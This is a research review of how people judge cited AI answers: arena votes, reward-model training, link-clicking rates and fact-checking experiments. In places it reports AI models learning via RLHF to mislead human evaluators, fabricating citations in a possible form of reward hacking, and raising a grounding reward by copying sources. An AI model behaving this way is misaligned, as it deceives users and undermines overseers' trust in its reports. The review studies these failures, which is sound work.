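The number of citations doesn't show whether they support the answer, so Miroyan and colleagues examined about 780 conversations more closely. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split each answer into claims, each paired with a cited page. The model then read the page and labelled it as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim.

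Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant citations 0.27. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with a one-unit lead in supporting citations has a 57.2% chance of winning the vote, compared with 56.7% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations".

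The data don't support so strong a conclusion. By a rough calculation, about 780 votes would give each coefficient a standard error of at least 0.07, and the difference between two coefficients a standard error of at least 0.1. Irrelevant citations therefore do seem to be associated with winning, but voters could value supporting citations considerably more without the analysis detecting it. The lack of a detected effect for contradictions is even weaker evidence, because contradictions are probably rare, as they were in Xu and colleagues' audit, and a small number of cases gives an imprecise estimate.

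The labels add more uncertainty. Human experts checked some of them, but Miroyan and colleagues give no agreement rate, and Goo and colleagues found that automated checkers often flag different citations. If Gemini often mistook one kind of citation for the other, the two coefficients would move closer together even if voters cared about the difference. Among the examples labeled "irrelevant", the researchers also found some sources on loosely related subjects and some claims that differed subtly from the source. A voter would have to read the page carefully to catch those, which is much harder than spotting Ding and colleagues' random links.

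Both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. Voters liked long answers, which have room for more supporting citations and more irrelevant ones, and the description of the citation analysis does not mention controlling for length.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reanalysed the same votes with length and citation count in one model. Across the whole dataset, length and citation count each still predicted winning, so the preference for citations is not just a preference for length. In the 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited at least one news source, length remained the main factor, but the effect of citation count was no longer significant. A sample of that size would normally reveal an effect as large as 0.209, so the effect was probably smaller there. Extra citations may add little once both answers look well sourced, but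 questions that lead to news articles may also differ from the rest.

Yang found no significant effect of the news sources' quality or political leaning either, and suggests that users may not look closely at sources as long as an answer cites some. The votes are a poor test of this because voters had few contrasting sources to compare. Roughly nine in ten news citations with a known rating went to high-quality outlets, and about 1% or fewer went to right-leaning ones.

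### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same voting method for questions about scientific literature and reports more than 20,000 votes. The 102 researchers in the initial phase were all graduate or PhD students with at least two peer-reviewed publications each, and they had an hour of training before they voted.

The site keeps constant much of what varied on Search Arena. One search system retrieves 30 passages from papers and gives the same set to both models. The site also removes formatting such as bold text and puts all citations in the same style. For 3,000 of the votes, OpenAI's o4-mini labelled whether each cited passage supported the answer. Zhao and colleagues then combined irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category.

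The table shows the coefficients from both sites and what a one-unit lead would do to an even contest.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | Chance of winning | SciArena | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | 57.2% | +0.155 | 53.9% |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | 56.7% | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) | 46.2% |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | 55.2% | +0.039 | 51.0% |
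| Length | +0.334 | 58.3% | +0.141 | 53.5% |

The researchers' votes therefore favoured answers with correct citations, and the number of citations hardly mattered. Irrelevant and contradicting citations were combined in one category, so it is unclear whether irrelevant citations alone would have counted against an answer or whether contradictions account for the penalty. The paper reports no human check of its labels, so they are no better documented than Search Arena's.

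In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, from August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) returned to 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They also used 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which annotators with or working towards PhDs judged answers to research questions. Their model held constant the length of the answers and how much content was unique to each. They did not measure support, but they separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they defined as

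diversity = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to one source. An answer that cites eight papers once each has a diversity of 3. One that cites the same eight papers twice each also scores 3, but with twice as many citations.

On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. On ResearchQA, the changes were +11.7 and −6.5 points. Zhao and colleagues found that more citations had a small positive effect in largely the same votes, but the two analyses measure different effects. With diversity held constant, additional citations are mostly repeats of sources that the answer already cites. Voters may have found those repeats distracting and still welcomed a new source.

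ResearchQA also shows how people react to a visible fault. Its answers have numbered citations and a reference list, and in a minority of cases the two do not match, for example because a number has no entry in the list. An increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models. Readers can see a missing entry without opening a source, so the result suggests that people notice and dislike untidy references, but it does not show whether they notice sources that don't support the answer.

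### Why the two sites disagree

Expertise probably explains part of the difference. A researcher is more likely than a casual user to know what a cited paper found, or at least to notice that a claim about it seems odd. SciArena's votes were also more consistent. A second expert chose the same result in 82% of cases, whereas on Search Arena, expert annotators agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, excluding ties, when chance would give 50%. But careless voting tends to shrink a coefficient towards zero, so it would not turn a penalty for irrelevant citations into a bonus.

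Experts may also be swayed by the look of citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes votes by PhD students and faculty on a third site, confusingly called ScienceArena. For literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently did better, even if they discussed each source only briefly, and they often beat answers that interpreted fewer works in more depth. In one example, the voter rejected an answer that had only five citations. Although the analysis is qualitative and gives no coefficients, and wide coverage is a real merit in a literature review, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts aren't influenced by citation counts.

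The task may matter as much as the voter. Someone who asks about scientific literature wants to know which papers say what, so a wrong citation makes the answer wrong. On Search Arena, many users wanted help with a decision or a problem. Even within this same pool of voters, the effect of citation count varied with the request. It was largest for requests for analysis and was not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

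SciArena and Search Arena also differ in how the systems found their sources. On SciArena, both models had the same passages, so a model with more bad citations had made worse use of them. On Search Arena, each system ran its own search, so one that retrieved more pages might cite more irrelevant ones but also find more useful material, which voters could have rewarded. For example, Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests when it used a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount.

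Miroyan and colleagues also entered a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could not search the web. It won 90 contests against search systems, lost 126 and tied 99. On the companion site for ordinary chat, where the researchers hid the search version's citations, the versions with and without search did about equally well. Visible citations could explain some of the difference between the two sites, but so could the questions, because those asked on Search Arena depended more on current information.

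None of these studies reports whether voters opened the sources. On Search Arena, people could vote without clicking a link. Hou and colleagues say that the annotators in both of their datasets had access to the cited sources, but they may not have read them. Researchers could have penalised answers with unsupportive citations because they checked the sources, because they already knew the papers, or because those answers were worse in other ways.

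One user asked whether researchers expand existing partnerships or form new ones in exceptional times such as the pandemic. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered that they tend to expand existing ones, and cited a study of emergency managers. That study is about a different profession, and its abstract mentions both existing and new partners. Zhao and colleagues on the SciArena team found this conflict when they examined a sample of answers that voters had rejected, but the vote does not show that the voter noticed it.

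The votes are better evidence of what people like in a cited answer than of whether they notice when its sources don't support it. To measure whether they notice, a site would have to log which links people open and ask them which citations they think are faulty.

### What votes teach a model

Developers can use such votes to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this step commonly uses the Bradley-Terry model, assigning a reward to each answer instead of a strength to each competitor. The developer then adjusts the original model to make it more likely to produce answers with high rewards.

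A reward model trained on votes like those from Search Arena could learn to score an irrelevant citation almost as highly as a supporting one. Irrelevant citations are easier to produce, because any page on roughly the right subject will do. Training would then reward citations that look like evidence, whether or not they support the answer. This could happen even if irrelevant citations did not influence anyone's vote, because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a model that judges answers can learn to rely on a feature that is merely correlated with people's preferences.

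*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a history and guide to the method, lists WebGPT and GopherCite among the method's early uses. Raters for those two systems saw the evidence itself, while Search Arena's voters had only links. Miroyan and colleagues propose using the Search Arena data to train reward models, and suggest combining the votes with objective measures, such as whether citations match claims. These studies give no evidence that any company has trained a search product on the votes without such a safeguard.

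*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Rewarding models only for correct answers or working programs raised people's approval and their acceptance of wrong work much less. The experiments used models that are now out of date, and they were not about citations.

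The most direct evidence on citations is recent and inconclusive. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also gone through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models generally, a difference of 41.5 percentage points in the larger of two analyses. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

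Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used surface features of the citations but had no information about whether the cited works existed. It favoured the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. This result would fit the idea that a reward for apparent evidence had encouraged fabrication. But Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Post-trained models may instead fabricate because they are better at following instructions, including instructions to give sources they do not have. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question. Invented references are also a different fault from the irrelevant pages that search systems cite.

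Developers often replace human voters with language models, which are cheaper, but these judges also have weaknesses. Hou and colleagues tested four open models as judges, without giving them access to the sources. They altered the reference list of one answer in each pair but not its text. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. Training a model on such judges' preferences would therefore reward a neat reference list much more than links that lead to the right pages.

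Models can also exploit a reward based directly on whether sources support their answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines training in which an automated checker rewards sentences that the sources support. Sentences that the model wrote itself failed the check more than three times as often as sentences it copied, so models could raise their reward by copying more. All the existing training methods in the comparison raised the reward, but two language models that judged whole answers did not prefer any method's answers to the original model's. Rewarding only supported sentences that the model had written itself did better than those methods, but its answers were only level with the original model's.

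## Working links beside wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether readers given good sources will use them to catch a wrong answer, which trust ratings and votes cannot show. They put working links to relevant and mostly accurate web pages under answers, half of which were wrong. A careful reader could have found the errors by opening the links. Most participants never opened one, and they accepted about 73% of the wrong answers that had links.

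### Sixteen people thinking aloud

The researchers began in June 2024 by watching 16 people over video calls. Each participant used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. The questions included whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could open any sources ChatGPT gave them but could not search the web themselves. They then repeated the questions with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong.

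In the first round, ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in nine. Participants therefore rarely rejected a right answer (underreliance) but often accepted a wrong one (overreliance). They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

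Follow-up prompts changed people's confidence more often than their answers. Participants gave the same answer in 44 of the 47 tasks they repeated, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

Sources were more useful. ChatGPT supplied them in 47 cases over both rounds, and participants checked them in 30. In seven of those 30, the participant reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one. For example, one participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about doubling grains of rice on the squares of a Go board, then learned from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. In four others, the participant still agreed with a wrong answer. These numbers are very small, and people probably check more diligently when a researcher is watching.

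### Links and explanations in the larger experiment

Kim and colleagues then published a plan for a larger experiment and ran it in August 2024 with 308 American adults from Prolific. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question they saw one response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, but participants did not know this. In each group of four, one response gave only the answer, one added an explanation, one added three links, and one added both.

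An explanation here is a paragraph of supporting detail, not an account of how the system reached its answer. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. They gave Perplexity the same prompts and randomly chose three of the links it gave. The linked pages were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, although the researchers could not verify every statement.

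The questions were deliberately hard. In a pilot with 50 people, fewer than half had answered each one correctly, so intuition was less accurate than random guessing.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
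| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | +0.15 | 0.55 |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% | +0.10 | 0.79 |

The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the group percentages, counting a rejected wrong answer as a detection and a rejected right answer as a false alarm. The values are approximate because they pool people with different habits. Sensitivity was negative without sources because the wrong answers to these questions sounded more plausible than the right ones.

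Sources made people better at telling wrong answers from right ones. When answers came without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right answers by about six. In their own analysis, Kim and colleagues also found that the effect of sources depended on whether the answer was right (p = 0.002). Explanations mainly raised participants' threshold for objecting, so they objected less to both right and wrong answers. Even the best sensitivity in the table was poor, at 0.15, compared with 0.84 for each of the invented reviewers, Anna and Ben.

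The same links also made wrong answers look better. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43. An experiment that collected only ratings, as Li and Aral's did, would have shown the gain in credibility but not the fall in agreement.

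### Why an explanation undoes much of the gain

When a wrong answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with it from 68.2% to 76.9%. That cancelled most of the 10-point improvement from the sources.

The main reason is probably that people find explanations persuasive whether or not they are true. Among ChatGPT responses with explanations but no sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers (5.51) about as highly as the justification for right ones (5.52). Readers can see an explanation's argument on the screen, but they have to open links to find one.

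An explanation may also make people less likely to check the sources. Participants opened a link under 27.9% of wrong answers that had sources alone and 22.1% of those that also had an explanation. Under right answers, the rates were 28.2% and 25.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Less clicking would explain little, however. Participants who opened a link did about 13 points better on wrong answers than those who did not. Even if clicking caused all of that difference, six fewer clicks per 100 answers would raise agreement with wrong answers by less than one point.

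Explanations do not seem to stop sources from reducing agreement with wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of sources on agreement depended on whether there was an explanation. The results fit a simpler account in which explanations raise agreement, sources lower agreement with wrong answers, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

Participants agreed with more right answers when they had both explanations and sources than when they had sources alone, so the results do not show that developers should remove explanations. If the percentages in the table held at other levels of system accuracy, readers would answer more questions correctly with both features whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both and about 69% with sources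 alone. With both, they would also accept more of the system's mistakes, which matters most where a single mistake could do serious harm.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. In another, it answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

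Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A self-contradictory explanation was therefore roughly as persuasive as none. In comments after the experiment, 19 people wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not create the contradictions on purpose. They occurred in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, participants could see the contradictions without opening a source, and Kim and colleagues expected that most people could notice them. Participants accepted seven in ten of these answers anyway, which suggests that the effort of following links is only part of the problem.

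### Who opened the links and what they gained

Participants opened links in 318 of the responses that had them (25.8%). Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one in all four of the responses where they could. Those 45 people account for 180 of the 318 responses.

In this experiment, participants opened links about as often under wrong answers (154 of 616) as under right ones (164 of 616). Low rates of checking would matter much less if people mostly checked wrong answers.

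When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. Participants chose when to click, so this gap doesn't show how much clicking helped. People who click may be more careful, which would make clicking look more useful than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because people who already know an answer have less reason to click. When Theta gave no sources, participants got 19.5% of these questions right, less than the 24.2% among people who had links but did not open them. Chance or prior knowledge might explain that difference, but clicking cannot, because neither group opened a link.

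About two thirds of the time, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer with sources had not opened any of the sources. They may have known the answer, guessed, or noticed something odd in the explanation. Rejecting an answer is therefore not evidence that the reader found a conflict with the source.

Among the people who opened a link, 63% still accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants opened a page, but not whether they read it or found the relevant passage. Participants who clicked spent about two minutes on a question, compared with about one minute for those who did not. An extra minute is not long to search up to three unfamiliar web pages. Some pages may not have settled the question, and others may have required a calculation, such as dividing one population by another.

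In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. One explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer."

### How often people open sources in ordinary use

People using Google on their own open cited sources far less often than participants in experiments, who know they have a task to complete. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults shared their browsing records for March 2025, which included 12,593 searches that produced an AI summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one, and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked a result on 15% of visits.

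The true figure for cited sources could be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April by rerunning the searches, so the links may have differed from those that people saw. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited any click on it to the summary.

A year later, the Pew researchers reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They found that people were still less likely to click a search result on pages with a summary, even after the analysis accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. Someone whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result. That estimate covers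 ordinary results, not cited sources, but the variation fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a small group did most of the clicking.

An experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen provides stronger evidence that the summaries cause the fall in clicks. It involved 1,065 people using Chrome on desktop computers, according to PPC Land. Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* explains that some participants saw Google's results with AI Overviews and others without, while a browser extension recorded two weeks of browsing. Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that citations inside the overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. This does not contradict Pew's 1%, which is a share of searches. In Pew's data, cited sources received roughly one in nine clicks on pages with a summary.

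Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran with 37,561 readers in autumn 2024. Some readers who searched the site saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles. Others saw only the usual results. Readers shown AI answers went straight to a cited article after about 14% of their searches.

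| Setting | How often people opened a cited source |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | 64% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | 26% of answers with sources |
| Lee and colleagues, Washington Post search | about 14% of searches |
| Pew Research Center, Google search | 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary |

Ding and colleagues' participants inspected citations on just under 10% of cited answers, a rate between those in the last two rows. The rates are not fully comparable because each study counts something slightly different, but the differences between them are too large for that alone to explain.

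The Washington Post figure probably overstates how often readers were trying to verify an answer. People search a newspaper's site to find articles, and the cited articles were at the top of the page. Clicks on cited articles rose by 14 percentage points while clicks on the usual results fell by 21, so many readers may have opened the article they wanted from the citations instead of the usual results. Lee and colleagues note that readers may click for detail, for verification, or to fill gaps in an answer, and the records do not show which.

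Google users also have good reasons not to open most sources, since many searches are trivial and the answer may match what the person already knew. But if sources help mainly when people open them, the benefit in Kim and colleagues' experiment will not carry over to ordinary search. At a click rate of 1%, people would open one source for every 100 wrong answers with useful links. Even in the experiment, fewer than four in ten of the people who opened a source under a wrong answer got the question right.

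### What prompts people to click

Researchers have tested a few cues that might make people open more sources, but none has solid evidence behind it.

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) of Delft University of Technology tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how people check its answers. They gave 57 people a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot was friendly in one version, with emojis and jokes, and scientific in the other, with statistics and technical terms. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error. Each reply had two links to accurate pages, and both versions pointed readers to them, but 38 of the 57 opened none.

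The chatbot's manner had no clear effect on how many different links people opened, and it did not significantly change their agreement with the chatbot, the accuracy of their answers, or their trust. However, Degachi and colleagues report that people viewed source pages more often with the friendly chatbot, counting repeat visits to the same page. They also report that the effect depended on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy opened more links with the friendly chatbot, while people with low health literacy opened more with the scientific one. The researchers suggest that the second group may have found the scientific answers hard to follow and looked for help.

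That explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Each literacy group had only 17 to 22 people, even before the researchers divided them between the two chatbots. Four participants viewed source pages more than 20 times each, while the typical participant viewed none. The analysis assumed that the variance in page views was about equal to the mean, but in the raw data it was roughly 16 times as large, so the results are probably much less statistically significant than reported.

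Participants' comments may be more informative than the regressions. Several thought that opening a link defeated the purpose of using a chatbot. One person used chatbots "to get information in one place" and would go to Google to find a web page. Another hadn't checked the links but was satisfied because the chatbot had included them. Others said they open links to explore a subject in more depth, so people may click out of curiosity as often as out of doubt.

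Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct information. One participant in the study read correctly that headache and fatigue were symptoms, reasoned that these could cause dizziness, and so marked a false statement as true. Degachi and colleagues did not find that people who opened more sources were more accurate. They suggest that their medical questions required more interpretation than Kim and colleagues' trivia questions.

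A reader's existing beliefs might also affect whether they check an answer's sources, since people have more reason to question an answer they disagree with. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tests only part of this idea.

In the experiment, 66 liberal and conservative Americans saw six chatbot answers on subjects such as gun laws and abortion, some with three citations and some with none. Participants trusted answers more when they were moderate or matched their own politics. Citations made no significant difference to their trust, even when an answer challenged their beliefs.

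With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ding and colleagues found. If people check what they distrust, they should open more sources when an answer contradicts their beliefs and leave errors that match them unchecked. The experiment could not test this because it measured only trust, and participants saw screenshots with no links to open. One of the Delft participants did fit the second part of this prediction, seeing no reason to doubt the chatbot because its answer matched what they already knew.

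The most promising cue is an admission of doubt from the chatbot, but the evidence comes from the six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues. Participants opened the source more than twice as often when the answer began with "I'm not sure". The phrase had a much smaller effect on what they accepted, reducing the number of accepted answers from 38 to 34 out of 60 with a matching source and from 36 to 30 with an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that expressed doubt works mainly against bad citations, but this conclusion depends on the second reduction being two answers larger than the first.

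Half of the chatbot's answers in the pilot were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues do not report separately how many right and wrong answers people accepted. It is therefore unclear whether the phrase expressing doubt helped participants catch errors or made them more reluctant to accept any answer. The experimental design determined when the chatbot used the phrase, regardless of how likely the answer was to be wrong. In a real product, the phrase would direct people to the right sources only if it appeared more often with wrong answers than with correct ones.

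## How well people judge when checking is the task

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, so its results depend heavily on whether people look at sources at all. Other researchers have paid people specifically to compare answers with a text, which better shows how well they judge what they read. In an Australian study of this kind, people with the full text caught about three quarters of the wrong answers, while those who had an AI's explanation instead caught about four in ten and were just as confident in their judgments.

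### Fifteen answers and three ways to check them

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, asked 162 Americans to check a dataset of 15 answers from an AI system, marking each as correct or incorrect. The system had read three general-interest articles about threatened animals and filled in five fields for each article: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

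The AI's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had a model write plausible wrong ones and showed participants a mix in which about 30% were wrong. For example, one article describes how scientists used camera traps to study the capercaillie, a Scottish bird, and the wrong answer named drones with thermal cameras instead. The researchers judged correctness by the article, so in this study noticing a wrong answer meant noticing an unsupported one.

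Participants checked the answers in one of three ways, with 54 people in each group. The first group had the full article as a searchable PDF. The second had the three paragraphs that a standard keyword-matching method ranked as closest to the answer. The third had an explanation written by an AI, and participants were told that a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct and explain its assessment.

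| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

On time and accuracy alone, the AI explanation looks helpful. It cut the time by almost half, counting only answers that participants judged correctly, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Participants also found the explanations more useful than the full article.

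### How similar accuracy hides different mistakes

Participants should have accepted about 70% of the answers, but those given the AI explanation accepted 86.5%. Acceptance rates are more informative than accuracy here, because someone who accepted every answer would have been right about 70% of the time.

Together, accuracy and acceptance are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each group caught. Let D be the detection rate for wrong answers and F the false alarm rate for right ones. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

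accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × D

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − F) + 0.3 × (1 − D)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes F:

D = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

For the full article, accuracy minus acceptance is 0.142, so D is about 74%. Putting that back into the first equation gives a false alarm rate of about 9%. The same steps for the other groups, followed by the signal detection formulas, give these results:

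| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

These figures are all calculated from group averages, and Irons and colleagues do not report them. They suggest that people given the AI explanation missed about 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people given the full article and 19% for those given the passages. The explanation group's accuracy was still close to that of the other groups because its members hardly ever rejected a right answer, and right answers were more than twice as common as wrong ones. All three groups were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the explanation seems mainly to have made people less willing to reject an answer.

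In the researchers' own analysis, participants with the AI explanation also did worse on the wrong answers than participants with the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the passages (by 1.78). The calculated gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points would fit those results if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 to 30 points, which is plausible when each person saw only four or five wrong answers.

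The detection rates are more reliable than the sensitivity estimate for the AI explanation. That estimate depends on a false alarm rate close to zero, where small changes in the rate shift the estimate a lot. If 29% of the answers had been wrong instead of 30%, the same averages would give a sensitivity of 1.7, and with 31% they would give 2.0. The explanation may therefore have left people's ability to tell right from wrong answers unchanged or reduced it somewhat.

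It is also unclear whether these results reflect the participants' ability or the AI's. The researchers asked the AI to justify every answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why the answer was wrong, and they left those explanations unchanged. Participants had no article to check the explanations against. Suppose the AI admitted the error in 40% of the wrong answers and defended the rest. Participants who simply believed every explanation would then have caught that 40% and rejected almost no right answers, which is nearly the pattern in the table. In that case, the group's high threshold would reflect how often the AI defended wrong answers more than any change in how people weighed the evidence.

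The results also apply only to people who looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's responses on an article if the participant never opened the PDF, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers, or spent less than 30 seconds on the article. They replaced anyone who lost two of the three articles this way.

The best method also depends on how common errors are. Suppose only 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the calculated rates stay the same. People with the AI explanation would be the most accurate of the three groups, at about 92%, even though they would catch only four of the ten errors. People with the passages would catch eight errors but also reject 14 right answers, which would make them the least accurate, at about 84%. An organisation that measured only accuracy would choose the explanation. If a missed error could harm someone,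 the passages might be better despite the false alarms.

### Short facts and longer summaries

Irons and colleagues also compared short factual answers, such as a study's location, with answers that combined several points, such as its main finding. They made this comparison after seeing the overall results and call it exploratory.

For the short answers, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For the longer answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

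The two shortcuts seem to have led to opposite errors. When answers were longer, people given the explanation accepted far more of them than people given the article did, and people given the passages accepted fewer. The researchers suggest that participants simply believed the explanation when checking was hard, and rejected answers when the passages lacked information they needed.

Another weakness is that the search method selected passages resembling the answer, even when the answer was wrong. This works well if the answer is "Alberta, Canada" and the article never mentions Canada, because the reader sees three paragraphs that don't mention it either. But it could mislead the reader if an answer accurately repeats one sentence of an article and omits a qualification that appears elsewhere.

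### What an AI verdict does to a reviewer

The AI explanation in the CSIRO study both gave a verdict and replaced the text. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier comparison of retrieved passages with ChatGPT explanations, has a similar limitation. It found that people relied too much on the explanations, but these included ChatGPT's verdict, while people who had only the passages saw no verdict.

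Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They then showed different parts of its output to paid raters, who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main comparison covers 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure, and its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them.

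Showing raters search results and quotations, but not the verdict, helped them without misleading them. When the verdict was right, they judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better still when the verdict was right, at 86%. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters who had no help. A wrong verdict with a confidence score but no quotations or reasoning also made raters significantly worse. A wrong verdict on its own seemed to do the same, but that result was not statistically significant.

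These sentences were the hardest for the fact-checker, and following its verdict would have worked better elsewhere. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time. A rater who copied every verdict would have been more accurate than a typical rater working alone, but would not have caught any of the errors the AI missed, which is the purpose of having a person check.

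An AI's verdicts may do less harm when the evidence is beside them. In *Show me the evidence*, all 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and could open two documents in the same window. Unlike Kim and colleagues' participants, they mostly read the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

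Explanations did not significantly change how often participants used wrong verdicts, but they did lead participants to read less. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations quoted the documents and described how each quotation affected the verdict, so participants could check them against the text, which Irons and colleagues' participants could not do.

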